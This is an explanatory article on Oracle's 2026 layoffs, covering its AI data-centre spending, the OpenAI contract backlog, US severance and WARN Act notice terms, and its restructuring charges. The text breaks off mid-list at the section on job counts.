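# Oracle's 2026 layoffs and its spending on AI infrastructure

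## Oracle's business before the layoffs

On 31 March 2026 Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, dismissed thousands of employees by email in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries. Press reports such as IBTimes UK's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs Globally in Sudden AI Pivot* put the total at 30,000. Oracle has never confirmed that figure, which is the top of the 20,000 to 30,000 range that The Next Web (2026) attributed to the investment bank TD Cowen. Much of the coverage tied the cuts to the cost of the data centres that Oracle was equipping for AI developers. Serving those developers was by far the fastest-growing of its main lines of business.

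### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison founded Oracle in 1977, and the company is now based in Austin, Texas. Its core product is still a database, software that stores the records of organizations such as banks and government agencies so that their other programs can retrieve them. Oracle also sells business applications for accounting, personnel, supply chains and sales, including NetSuite, a suite mainly for small and medium-sized firms. It owns the programming language Java, sells servers and storage machines, and employs consultants who install and maintain its products for customers. Since buying Cerner, a maker of patient-record systems for hospitals, it has also sold health software under the name Oracle Health.

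Customers pay for these products in different ways. Under the older arrangement, a customer buys a software licence, usually a perpetual one, runs the program on its own machines and pays Oracle an annual fee for support. With cloud applications, the customer pays for a subscription and Oracle runs the program in its data centres. With cloud infrastructure, the customer rents Oracle's computers and decides what to run on them. AI developers mostly rent GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in very large numbers.

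Oracle's financial year runs from 1 June to 31 May and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 therefore covers June 2025 to May 2026, and the dismissals of 31 March fell in its last quarter. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, gives revenue for that year and the one before:

| Revenue ($ billion) | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
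|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 10.2 | 18.1 | +77% |
| Cloud applications | 14.3 | 15.9 | +11% |
| Software licences | 5.2 | 4.7 | −9% |
| Software support | 19.5 | 19.8 | +1% |
| Hardware | 2.9 | 3.1 | +5% |
| Services | 5.2 | 5.7 | +10% |
| Total | 57.4 | 67.4 | +17% |

Rented computing accounted for $7.9 billion of the $10 billion growth in revenue, and its share of total revenue rose from about 18% to 27%. Support fees remained the largest single source of revenue but barely changed. In its June 2026 results, Oracle (2026) attributed the decline in software revenue to customers moving from their own machines to the cloud, so part of that lost revenue was recorded as cloud revenue instead.

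Oracle can produce another copy of a database program at almost no cost, but serving another large computing customer takes floor space, electricity and chips. The direct cost of providing cloud services and software support rose 56% in fiscal 2026, nearly all of it because of infrastructure, and the margin of the cloud and software business fell from 63% to 59%. Although Oracle leases substantially all of its roughly 181 data centre locations, the book value of its property and equipment more than doubled in the year, from $43.5 billion to $100 billion. Its purchases are largely servers and networking equipment for those sites, along with the work of fitting out the buildings.

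### OpenAI and Stargate

Much of this change in scale comes from one customer, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) describes the commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Builders measure a data centre's capacity by the electric power it can draw. OpenAI has since used the name Stargate for its whole data centre programme, including work with partners who were not part of the original announcement.

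The terms of Oracle's share became public in stages. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed in a regulatory filing a cloud agreement that would bring in more than $30 billion of revenue in a single year (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A month later, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle would develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, but did not give a price. The price became public in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years. According to Built In's *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (2025), the Journal reported that the contract would start in 2027.

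Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) described a partnership with Oracle that "exceeds $300 billion" over the next five years. This supports the size of the reported figure but doesn't fully match its terms. OpenAI's five years start in September 2025 rather than 2027, and a partnership worth that much may not be a single purchase contract.

Fortune (2025) compared 600 megawatts to the electricity demand of roughly 450,000 to 600,000 homes. At that rate, 4.5 gigawatts would supply between 3.4 and 4.5 million homes. By September 2025, the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was running on Oracle's cloud, and OpenAI had begun training models there. Oracle was also to develop sites in Shackelford County, Texas, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and in Wisconsin. These three sites and a possible extension near Abilene could deliver more than 5.5 gigawatts, but most of that capacity had yet to be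 built.

### The contract backlog

When a customer signs a contract of this kind, Oracle adds the price to its contract backlog, the value of signed contracts that it has not yet delivered or counted as revenue. Its filings call this backlog remaining performance obligations. The backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. Oracle (2025) attributed the increase to four contracts with three customers, whom its results release did not name. SiliconANGLE identified OpenAI as one of them.

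It kept rising. In December, Oracle (2025) reported $523 billion for the end of November and attributed the increase to new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others. The figure reached $553 billion in February 2026, a month before the layoffs, and $638 billion in May. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion for the end of August.

These totals depend heavily on one customer, OpenAI. If the backlog includes all of the reported $300 billion, OpenAI made up about 57% of the November figure. This share is an estimate because Oracle's results releases do not break down the backlog by customer, but SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Oracle slide 10% on revenue miss and rising capital expenditures* (2025) also attributed much of the backlog to OpenAI.

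Most of the money is also years away. Of the $638 billion in May 2026, Oracle expected to count 12%, or about $77 billion, as revenue within twelve months. It expected another 34% in the two years after that, 34% in the following two, and the remaining 20% later. Oracle's September 2025 forecast also placed much of the revenue in later years, with cloud infrastructure revenue rising from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion four years later. The $18 billion figure proved accurate. The later figures depend on Oracle and its partners finishing data centres, and on customers being able to pay when the centres are ready.

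Oracle acknowledges both risks in its annual report. It warns that its investments in capacity may require "significant cash outlays before, or in excess of, the revenues" they generate, and that if a key customer cannot pay, Oracle could be committed for years to space that earns nothing. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told SiliconANGLE in December 2025 that the longer contracts wait in the backlog, the more likely it is that some customers will be unable to honour them.

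### From a signed contract to cash

A company can have large signed contracts and still be short of cash, as an invented example shows. Suppose a customer agrees to rent one data centre from Oracle for five years at $2 billion a year, with payments starting when it opens. Oracle spends $3 billion a year for two years to equip the site, then $0.5 billion a year on rent, power and staff. The example ignores interest and tax.

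| Year | Customer pays | Running costs | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cumulative cash | Backlog at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −4.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

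*Invented figures, in $ billion.*

Capital expenditure is cash spent on long-lived assets, here the $6 billion of equipment. Free cash flow is the cash from operations (here, the customer's payments less running costs) minus capital expenditure. At the end of year 2, the backlog is still the full $10 billion, and the company has spent $6 billion that must come from its other businesses, lenders or shareholders. It does not recover all of that money until the end of year 6.

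Profit differs from cash flow because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which Oracle sets at six years for its servers. The hypothetical data centre therefore records a cost of $1 billion a year from the day it opens, and a profit of $0.5 billion a year from year 3. In years 1 and 2, the company spends $6 billion on the project, but its profit doesn't change. A business that is building quickly can thus accurately report healthy earnings and deeply negative free cash flow at the same time.

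Suppose that in year 2 the same company dismisses staff who earn a total of $0.3 billion a year, and owes them $0.2 billion in severance. It records a restructuring charge of $0.2 billion, the accounting expense for severance and other costs of closing down an activity, such as ending contracts early. The full charge reduces profit for year 2, even if the company pays half of the severance in year 3. The salary savings come afterwards and repeat every year. The restructuring charge therefore measures the cost of dismissing people, not the amount the company saves.

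Under some of Oracle's contracts, customers bear part of the construction costs. In March 2026 Oracle (2026) said that most of the latest growth in its backlog came from AI contracts under which the customer either pays for the GPUs in advance or buys and supplies them. By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under Oracle's large AI contracts. If the customer in the example paid $4 billion of its $10 billion during construction, the low point would be $2 billion instead of $6 billion. These arrangements reduce the problem, but $75 billion is only about 12% of Oracle's $638 billion backlog.

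### Leadership and profits in early 2026

Ellison was still executive chair and chief technology officer in the spring of 2026. SiliconANGLE had described him a few months before as the company's most influential executive. Clay Magouyrk, from the cloud infrastructure business, and Mike Sicilia, from the division that makes software for particular industries, had both been chief executives since September 2025. They succeeded Safra Catz, who had held the post since 2014 and stayed on the board as executive vice chair. Doug Kehring presented the December results as principal financial officer. Hilary Maxson took over the top finance job in April, joining from Schneider Electric as chief financial officer after the layoff emails had gone out.

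Oracle's net income for September to November 2025 was $6.135 billion (Oracle, 2026), up 95% from $3.15 billion a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a one-off gain of $2.7 billion before tax on the sale of Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere. Many accounts contrast the layoffs with this profit, although it comes from an earlier quarter. The website Noqta, for instance, wrote that Oracle was cutting jobs despite the 95% jump in quarterly net income.

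Oracle published its last results before the layoffs on 10 March 2026, covering December to February. Net income was $3.72 billion, up 27% from $2.94 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue grew 22% to $17.2 billion, and cloud infrastructure revenue grew 84%. However, Gerut (2026), in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*, put free cash flow over the preceding twelve months at minus $24.7 billion.

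## The dismissals of 31 March 2026 and what US staff were offered

On Tuesday 31 March 2026, three weeks after publishing those results, Oracle began sending dismissal emails signed "Oracle Leadership". Bloomberg had reported on 5 March that the company planned to cut thousands of jobs, but according to The Next Web the recipients had no warning from their managers or HR. The Next Web reported that the emails arrived at about 6 a.m. local time, but according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs*, US staff reported receiving them at about 3 a.m. Pacific time and 6 a.m. Eastern time. Those times are the same moment, so Oracle probably sent the US emails at the same time.

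### What Oracle wrote and what staff posted

Business Today's *Today is your last working day* (2026) reproduces the email in full. Oracle wrote that, after considering its "current business needs", it had decided to eliminate the recipient's role "as part of a broader organizational change". It gave no other reason and did not mention AI, data centres, the company's finances or the number of people leaving.

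In the rest of the email, Oracle asked for a personal email address, warned that access to computers, email, voicemail and files would end "soon", and forbade recipients to keep confidential information. They would receive severance after signing their termination paperwork. Details of the severance and a termination date would arrive through DocuSign, an electronic signature service. The termination date therefore differed from the last working day, 31 March, and much of what a dismissed US employee kept or lost depended on the gap between the two.

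Most other details of the day come from employees. Anonymous posts on Reddit and on Blind, a forum for professionals, described cuts of at least 30% in some teams, including what The Next Web identifies as the Revenue and Health Sciences unit and the SaaS and Virtual Operations Services unit. Posts also added Uruguay to the list of affected countries and suggested that the cuts in Canada, Mexico and Uruguay came before those in the US. Oracle has not confirmed any of these details.

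Other employees posted under their own names. Fisher (2026), in *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs to Fund Its AI Gamble*, quotes Venkatraman Raguraman, a principal product manager, who called the news "a shock" on LinkedIn. CPA Practice Advisor's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in Latest Sign of Tough Times* mentions similar posts by software engineers, account executives and program managers. These posts are good evidence that the cuts reached several occupations, but they can't reliably show how large the cuts were or how they fell across the company, because people who had kept their jobs had little reason to post.

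One employee told the news site TechCrunch that, before the dismissal email arrived, the company's remote-access system showed that the user no longer existed and their Slack account was gone, according to NDTV's *Laid-Off Oracle Employees Tried To Negotiate Severance After Mass Job Cuts*.

### Oracle's response and the date of the event

Oracle declined to comment when CNBC reported the layoffs that day. *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*, by Singh and Dey, noted that the company filed a legal notice in Washington state the same evening. The notice covered staff at Oracle's Seattle offices and remote workers in the state, and described a "reduction in force and other terminations". Oracle has never given a worldwide total for the layoffs.

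The event is often listed under early April because many articles carry a date of 1 April or later. Reuters' *Oracle begins cutting thousands of jobs, CNBC reports* (2026), for example, has a dateline of 31 March but ran in a Malaysian newspaper on 1 April. Business Today published the email at 10:28 a.m. on 1 April in India, when it was still the evening of 31 March in California. Oracle's formal notices for California and New York followed on 2 April, according to *Oracle America* in US WARN layoff notices, a database of state filings.

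### The severance formula

The US terms became public through internal documents that Business Insider saw. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers, Separation Pay Falls Short* summarises them: four weeks of base salary for the first year of service and one more week for each further year, up to a maximum of 26 weeks. The last year counts as a full one if the employee worked at least six months of it. For someone with *n* counted years, the formula is:

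weeks of base pay = 4 + (*n* − 1), up to 26

Someone with eight years' service, the company's average, would receive 4 + 7 = 11 weeks. The formula reaches its maximum of 26 weeks at 23 years.

Block, a payments company that had recently dismissed nearly half its staff, gave 20 weeks plus one for each year of service, and six months of health cover. In *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle* (2026), dismissed Oracle employees organised as the Core Group demanded 16 weeks plus two for each year. The table applies all three formulas.

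| Years of service | Oracle's offer (weeks) | Block's formula (weeks) | Core Group's demand (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 8 | 25 | 26 |
| 8 | 11 | 28 | 32 |
| 15 | 18 | 35 | 46 |
| 23 | 26 | 43 | 62 |
| 30 | 26 | 50 | 76 |

The gap is proportionally widest for recent hires. A first-year employee at Oracle would get less than a fifth of what they would get under Block's formula.

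Oracle also offered one month of COBRA coverage, which lets former employees in the United States stay on their employer's health plan. To get the package, employees had to sign a release giving up their right to sue the company.

Many of these people earned more than their base salary. Like other technology companies, Oracle pays some staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's, on set dates if the employee still works there. According to NDTV, staff forfeited any shares that had not vested by their termination date, including those awarded to persuade them to stay or in connection with a promotion.

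Some employees lost unvested shares worth far more than their severance. NDTV, citing Time, describes a long-serving employee who lost nearly $1 million in shares that were four months from vesting. Stock made up about 70% of that person's compensation. If base salary was the other 30%, even the maximum severance of 26 weeks' base pay would equal less than eight weeks of total pay. That case is extreme, but 27% of the 272 dismissed employees who answered a survey had shares due to vest within 90 days, according to CXM's *Oracle Rejects Laid-Off Workers’ Petition*. Former employees and a worker advocacy group organised the survey, and people who lost more may have been more willing to answer it.

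### Sixty days' notice and a same-day last working day

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a federal law that took effect in 1989, requires larger employers to give written notice 60 days before a mass layoff or site closure, so that workers have time to look for another job or retrain. An employer that fails to give this notice may owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, according to the US Department of Labor.

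An email that makes today the last working day can still comply with this rule. The 60 days run to the date employment ends, and an employer can tell people to stop work at once while keeping them on the payroll until then. Oracle's filings fit that pattern. It dated its California notices 2 April and gave an effective date of 1 June, exactly 60 days later. For New York, where state law requires 90 days, the effective date was 1 July, exactly 90 days after the notice.

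An employer might instead end employment immediately and pay 60 days' wages. The Labor Department says, in an answer that J. J. Keller reproduces, that this still violates the Act but that the employer has generally already paid the penalty. Voluntary payments and any period of notice reduce what the employer owes.

Not every layoff at a large company triggers the Act. As Legal Aid at Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act* explains, a mass layoff means one of the following within 30 days:

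- the employer dismisses at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the workforce;
- it dismisses 500 people, whatever the size of the workforce;
- it closes a whole site and dismisses at least 50 people there.

These tests apply to a "single site of employment", not to the company as a whole. If a company dismisses 60 of the 300 people at one site, it meets the test of 50 but not the test of one third, so federal law requires no notice. A company can therefore dismiss thousands of people across the country without having to give many of them notice under the Act, although some states have stricter laws.

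Remote workers are the main point of dispute. According to CXM, employers sometimes argue that a remote employee's home counts as the site, which then has one worker and can never reach 50. NDTV reported Oracle's position that staff it classed as remote did not qualify if they lived outside states with stronger protections. Some of them said they had not known of the classification, lived near an Oracle office and worked there part of the week. The Core Group alleged that Oracle had reclassified many people retroactively, and that some received no notice while colleagues on the same team did.

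The Act does not define a single site, as McDermott's *WARN Act risks for remote workforces after Dargon* points out, but Labor Department regulations do. For employees who work away from the employer's regular sites, it is their home base, the place their work comes from, or the place they report to. A Delaware bankruptcy court held in *Hoover v. Drivetrain* (2022) that this rule covers remote staff, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives Oracle's remote staff a serious argument that the rule covers them.

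The classification can affect people in the office too. Suppose 90 people work in an office and another 15 report to it remotely, and the company dismisses 40 of the office workers and all 15 remote workers. If the remote workers count towards the office, the layoff covers 55 of 105 people, and all 55 are entitled to notice. If they don't, the office has lost only 40 people, and none of the 55 is entitled to notice.

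Oracle did include remote workers in its Washington notice, so it treated at least some remote employees as covered by the rules. State law may explain the difference.

### What the termination date changed

The Core Group said staff outside the Act's protection received nine days' notice, so their employment would have ended about 9 April. Staff at covered sites in California or Washington remained employed until 1 June. If Oracle applied the reported rule on shares consistently, only staff at the covered sites would have received an award due to vest in May. The Core Group also complained that health insurance ended ten days after the layoff notice.

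The difference in cash may have been much smaller. A former employee told TechCrunch that Oracle counted the two months of notice pay toward severance. If so, someone with eight years' service at a covered site would receive about 8.6 weeks of pay during the notice period and another 2.4 weeks of severance, for a total of 11 weeks. A colleague with the same service but no WARN protection would receive nine days of pay and then the full 11 weeks of severance, which is slightly more.

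A Change.org petition, *Support Oracle Workers in Securing Fair Severance*, goes further, arguing that people with less than seven years' service received less than the Act guarantees. But the formula gives people with six counted years nine weeks' pay, or 63 days, so only those with five or fewer could fall short. They would still have a claim only if Oracle stopped paying them before the 60 days were up. If it paid them until 1 June, it met the notice requirement, even if it gave them no severance on top. The petition includes no pay records to show which happened.

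Staff on H-1B visas, which are temporary US visas for skilled workers with a sponsoring employer, had another deadline. After their job ends, they have up to 60 days, or less if their permitted stay expires sooner, to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country. If that period runs from the termination date, someone whose employment ended on 9 April had until 8 June, 69 days after the email. Someone who stayed on the payroll until 1 June had until 31 July, 122 days after the email. This explains why the Core Group demanded, among other things, that Oracle keep all H-1B staff in active employment until at least 1 June. Severance pay would not have extended the deadline, because it does not prolong employment.

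### Attempts to win better terms

The Core Group's letter was the main attempt by US staff to negotiate together. What We Will, a worker advocacy centre, and the Tech Workers Coalition coordinated it. Besides higher severance, the group asked Oracle to:

- release all shares due to vest within six months;
- pay for six months of health insurance, whether or not the employee signed the release;
- give remote workers the full 60 days' notice pay on top of severance;
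- review the dismissal of anyone on or recently back from protected leave.

It set a deadline of 21 April and said that members would otherwise speak publicly.

Oracle replied on the day of the deadline. According to the Change.org petition, Oracle said that its existing severance plan governed the terms and that it would discuss concerns only with individuals. The organisers then planned for former employees to send near-identical letters at the same time, and said that more than 268 people had committed to this. The Core Group pointed out that US labour law protects employees who act together from retaliation, even without a union. However, the law does not oblige a company to bargain with a group without a recognised union.

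Counts of the campaign's supporters vary widely. TechCrunch saw a letter with at least 90 signatures. The Core Group claimed more than 200 confirmed signers and more than 600 people "engaged in conversation", and the Change.org page later referred to more than 500 current and former employees. Even the largest count is a small fraction of the thousands of people Oracle dismissed, but anyone who needed the money quickly had to sign the release, which gave them a reason to stay out of the campaign.

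There is no public sign that the campaign changed the terms. An employee told TechCrunch that Oracle had treated its offer as take-it-or-leave-it, and Oracle declined to comment on the negotiations. Oracle kept the 26-week cap and the loss of unvested shares when it cut more jobs in September, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations* (2026). A voluntary programme for US staff in October offered six weeks' severance, according to Chowdhury's *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (2026).

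No lawsuits by dismissed staff over the March layoffs are publicly known. The closest thing is a notice by the class-action law firm Strauss Borrelli, *Oracle (Missouri) WARN Act Investigation*, announcing that it was looking into a layoff at Oracle's Kansas City site. Oracle had notified Missouri of that layoff on 31 March. Law firms often publish such notices to find clients, and an investigation like this is not a court case.

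### Severance compared with the cost of losing a job

Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for decades, far longer than the weeks that severance covers. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter measured this loss in a 2011 study of US mass layoffs, and SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) applies the study to Oracle. Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much less men earned after a mass layoff than they would have earned otherwise. They added up the losses over twenty years in present value, which gives less weight to later losses.

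Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8%. At a discount rate of 5%, these losses are equivalent to earning about 11% and 22% less, respectively, every year for twenty years.

Oracle's maximum severance of 26 weeks' base pay would cover about 36% of the smaller loss and 18% of the larger. The 11 weeks for someone with eight years' service would cover about 15% and 8%. Severance does not normally aim to replace lifetime losses, at Oracle or elsewhere, so these percentages indicate how much of the risk stays with the worker, not whether the offer was fair by industry standards.

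The study may also be a poor guide to software staff in 2026. Its results are averages for men across the economy, and its data end in 2008. Programmers can often take their skills to another employer more easily than a steelworker whose local plant has closed, which would make their losses smaller. People who held a lot of unvested stock might lose more than a comparison of salaries would show, particularly if their next employer pays mostly in cash.

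National unemployment may also be a poor guide to the job market these workers entered. More than 70 technology companies had already cut about 40,000 jobs in the first three months of 2026, according to Singh and Dey, so many people with similar experience were also looking for work. A software engineer could face a weak job market while the national rate remained low, which would make the 1.4-year figure too optimistic.

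## The restructuring plan behind the cuts

The dismissals of 31 March were one round of the Fiscal 2026 Oracle Restructuring Plan, which Oracle had approved in the summer of 2025. Oracle's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report for June to August 2025, put the plan's cost at up to $1.6 billion. Oracle has since raised that estimate twice, to about $2.8 billion. By the end of February 2026, a month before the dismissal emails went out, it had already recorded more than half of the plan's cost for fiscal 2026.

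### How Oracle accounts for a layoff

A restructuring plan starts with a decision by management and an estimate of the total cost. Oracle publishes the estimate in the notes to its accounts and revises it as the plan changes. The estimate is like a forecast. It doesn't itself reduce profit or move any cash, and the final cost can be higher or lower. Some press reports blur this point. Asianet Newsable, for instance, described the estimate as a "pool" of money that Oracle had increased.

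The company records the expense later, as it decides on particular cuts. Under US accounting rules, a company that pays severance under a standing policy records the cost once payment is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount, which can be before employees know about the layoff. If the company draws up special terms for a single layoff, it generally can't record the cost until it has told the people affected. Oracle told dismissed staff in April that its existing severance plan governed their terms, so the first rule probably applied to most of its US cuts.

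The charge reduces profit as soon as Oracle records it, and Oracle carries the unpaid part as a liability. In the plan's first quarter, Oracle recorded $415 million in charges and paid $62 million, leaving $353 million unpaid at the end of August 2025.

Oracle also corrects charges that turn out too high or too low. In fiscal 2026 these corrections added $164 million, or 10%, to the $1,640 million it had first booked under the plan. Under its previous plan, corrections slightly reduced the cost in both years.

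The date of a charge is only a rough guide to when people left. Staff covered by the California notice, for example, stayed employed until 1 June, the first day of fiscal 2027, so Oracle could book their severance in one financial year and pay it in the next. Delays like this help explain why Oracle still owed $567 million under the plan on 31 May 2026, after paying $1,236 million.

### How the estimate grew

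The table sets the charges for each quarter against the estimate that Oracle published after the quarter ended.

| Quarter | Charge ($ million) | Total booked so far | Estimate for the whole plan | Left to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 415 | 415 | 1,614 | 1,199 |
| September–November 2025 | 411 | 826 | 1,614 | 788 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 156 | 982 | about 2,100 | about 1,100 |
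| March–May 2026 | 822 | 1,804 | 2,103 | 299 |
| June–August 2026 | about 300 | about 2,100 | about 2,800 | about 700 |

*The charges in the last two rows are the differences between successive totals.*

The first increase came on 11 March 2026, the day after Oracle's quarterly results and 20 days before the emails. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) presented it as a sign that the expected layoffs might be larger than first thought. The later figures support that reading. Oracle booked $822 million between March and May, $190 million more than the $632 million left under the old estimate.

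The $822 million covers three months of cuts in every country, not just those of 31 March, along with any corrections to earlier charges. Oracle may have recorded some of the cost of the March dismissals in the previous quarter, if it already considered them probable in February. That amount can't be large, because the whole charge for December to February was $156 million, the lowest of the five quarters.

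Between August 2025 and May 2026, the expected cost for the cloud and software business rose from $484 million to $786 million, which accounts for 62% of the total increase in the estimate. The largest category was still "other", at $835 million, which is mainly severance for people outside Oracle's three operating businesses.

By the end of August 2026, Oracle had used up almost all of the $2.1 billion. In September it added $700 million for "additional actions that we expect to take", according to *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg and the company's filing. The article puts the new total at about $2.8 billion, most of it severance, with around $2.1 billion already booked. The $700 million was an increase in the estimate, not money already set aside as the headline suggests, and most or all of it had yet to reduce Oracle's profit.

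### Comparison with the two previous years

Oracle was cutting jobs before this plan, but on a much smaller scale. Its 2024 Restructuring Plan cost $432 million in fiscal 2024 and $314 million in fiscal 2025, a total of $746 million. The first estimate for the 2026 plan was already more than twice that. The next table combines all of Oracle's restructuring plans, including what remains of older ones.

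| $ million | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring charges | 404 | 299 | 1,779 |
| Cash paid | 369 | 328 | 1,341 |
| Still owed at year end | 236 | 212 | 653 |

Restructuring charges in fiscal 2026 were almost six times those of the year before. They rose from about 0.5% of revenue to 2.6%, so Oracle's growth explains little of the increase. Total charges for 2026 were slightly below the $1,804 million for the 2026 plan because Oracle reduced its earlier charges for older plans by $25 million.

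A higher number appears in much of the press coverage. GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption* (2026) reported that Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs, compared with $374 million in fiscal 2025. Both numbers come from a line in the accounts that also includes other operating expenses ($59 million and $75 million, respectively). "Spent" is also misleading, because $1.84 billion is an accounting expense. Oracle paid out about half a billion dollars less than that in cash for restructuring in fiscal 2026.

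### The rounds before and after 31 March

In the first known round under the plan, Oracle laid off more than 3,000 people in August and September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that tracks large restructurings, dates the announcement to 5 September. It lists cuts in the United States, India, the Philippines, Canada and Romania, affecting Oracle's cloud infrastructure and health divisions among others. In Romania, Oracle planned to cut 404 jobs, with extended paid notice and severance based on length of service. Eurofound expected the job losses to take effect between 3 November 2025 and 3 January 2026.

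The press counted 3,000 departures but probably missed many others. Oracle booked $826 million in restructuring costs between June and November 2025, which would come to about $275,000 for each of 3,000 people.

Cuts continued after 31 March. In June 2026 Oracle dismissed around 500 of its roughly 4,000 employees in Romania, according to Stanciuc. In August it was reported to be planning another round, in which some teams would lose a double-digit percentage of their staff. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* relayed this as an unconfirmed claim, but new dismissals followed within weeks.

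They began on Monday 14 September, two working days after Oracle disclosed the $700 million increase. As on 31 March, some employees got the news on their last working day, according to Stanciuc's *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (2026). *Oracle закладывает дальнейший рост расходов на реструктуризацию* (2026), from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы, quotes emails that again referred to Oracle's current business needs and a broader organisational change.

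Oracle did not say how many jobs it cut in this round. The best evidence of which parts of the company were affected is *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026), which draws on dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who said they had just lost their jobs. They worked in several functions, including engineering and customer success, and in divisions such as NetSuite, the former Cerner health business and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the company's fastest-growing business. Like those from March, these posts cannot show how large the cuts were.

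Oracle kept hiring for AI and data centre roles while it was cutting jobs, according to Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*. Rhos Dyke, who founded a consultancy that sells and installs Oracle products, told Millward that the layoffs could mean more business for Oracle's outside partners.

The voluntary programme for US staff followed in October. Oracle's results for September to November 2026, due in December, should show how much of the remaining $700 million or so it booked in that quarter.

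### Why one plan produces many rounds

Employment law is part of the reason the cuts are spread over so many months. At the end of May 2026, about 92,000 of Oracle's 141,000 employees worked outside the United States, some of them in EU countries. According to Stanciuc's article on the $700 million, the EU's Collective Redundancies Directive requires an employer planning cuts above certain thresholds to first consult workers' representatives on how to avoid or reduce them, and then notify the public authorities in writing. The dismissals can take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notification, and member states can extend the wait to 60 days.

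In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that dismissals are invalid if the employer has failed to notify the authorities, and that the employer cannot fix this by notifying them later. A layoff decision at Oracle's headquarters can therefore end an employee's work in Texas the same day, while a colleague's job in Bucharest can end months later.

US rules, however, did not require Oracle to divide up its layoffs, and it still dismissed US staff in at least three rounds in just over a year. The two increases in the estimate suggest that management decided on further cuts as the plan went along, rather than carrying out a fixed list from the summer of 2025.

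### How the stated purpose changed

Oracle changed its description of the 2026 plan while the plan was under way. It had said that it adopted its 2024 plan to make operations more efficient, because of acquisitions and other operational matters. Oracle repeated this explanation almost word for word in its first two quarterly reports on the 2026 plan, for the periods ending in August and November 2025, and did not mention AI as a reason.

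In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Oracle no longer mentioned acquisitions when describing the plan. It wrote that the plan would implement "certain strategic measures" and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". Oracle had already linked restructuring to AI in its results release on 10 March, three weeks before the layoffs. It reported then that AI tools for writing code had become so efficient that it was restructuring its product development teams into smaller groups.

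Oracle had approved a plan costing $1.6 billion, and booked $826 million of that cost, before it added AI to its description of the plan. The later cuts may have had a different motive from the earlier ones, or Oracle may have given the same programme a new justification. The change in wording is not enough to tell which is true, or how much work AI had taken over.

### The risks Oracle acknowledges

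In its annual report, Oracle warns investors that its periodic restructurings "can be disruptive". It states that they have already led to higher restructuring costs and lower productivity, and could do so again. It also names several further dangers:

- too few sufficiently skilled people in certain roles;
- the loss of valuable knowledge about how the company works;
- damage to morale, which could lead more employees to leave;
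- extra duties for the remaining staff during hiring freezes, which could make them less productive;
- savings that arrive late, fall short or never appear.

Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is weak evidence that Oracle expects them to happen. The admission about productivity deserves more attention because it describes something that has already happened. Oracle gives no figure for the loss and doesn't include such losses in the restructuring charge. If a smaller team takes longer to fix a customer's database, the cost appears elsewhere in the accounts, perhaps as lower revenue because the customer doesn't renew its contract.

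Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts in September that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect Oracle's profit margins. Oracle again listed disruption from workforce restructurings among the risks to its business in its results release that month.

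## How many jobs went, and which ones

Oracle employed about 21,000 fewer people at the end of fiscal 2026 than at the start. It has never published how many people it dismissed, either on 31 March or over the whole year. Coverage of the layoffs mixes up four quantities:

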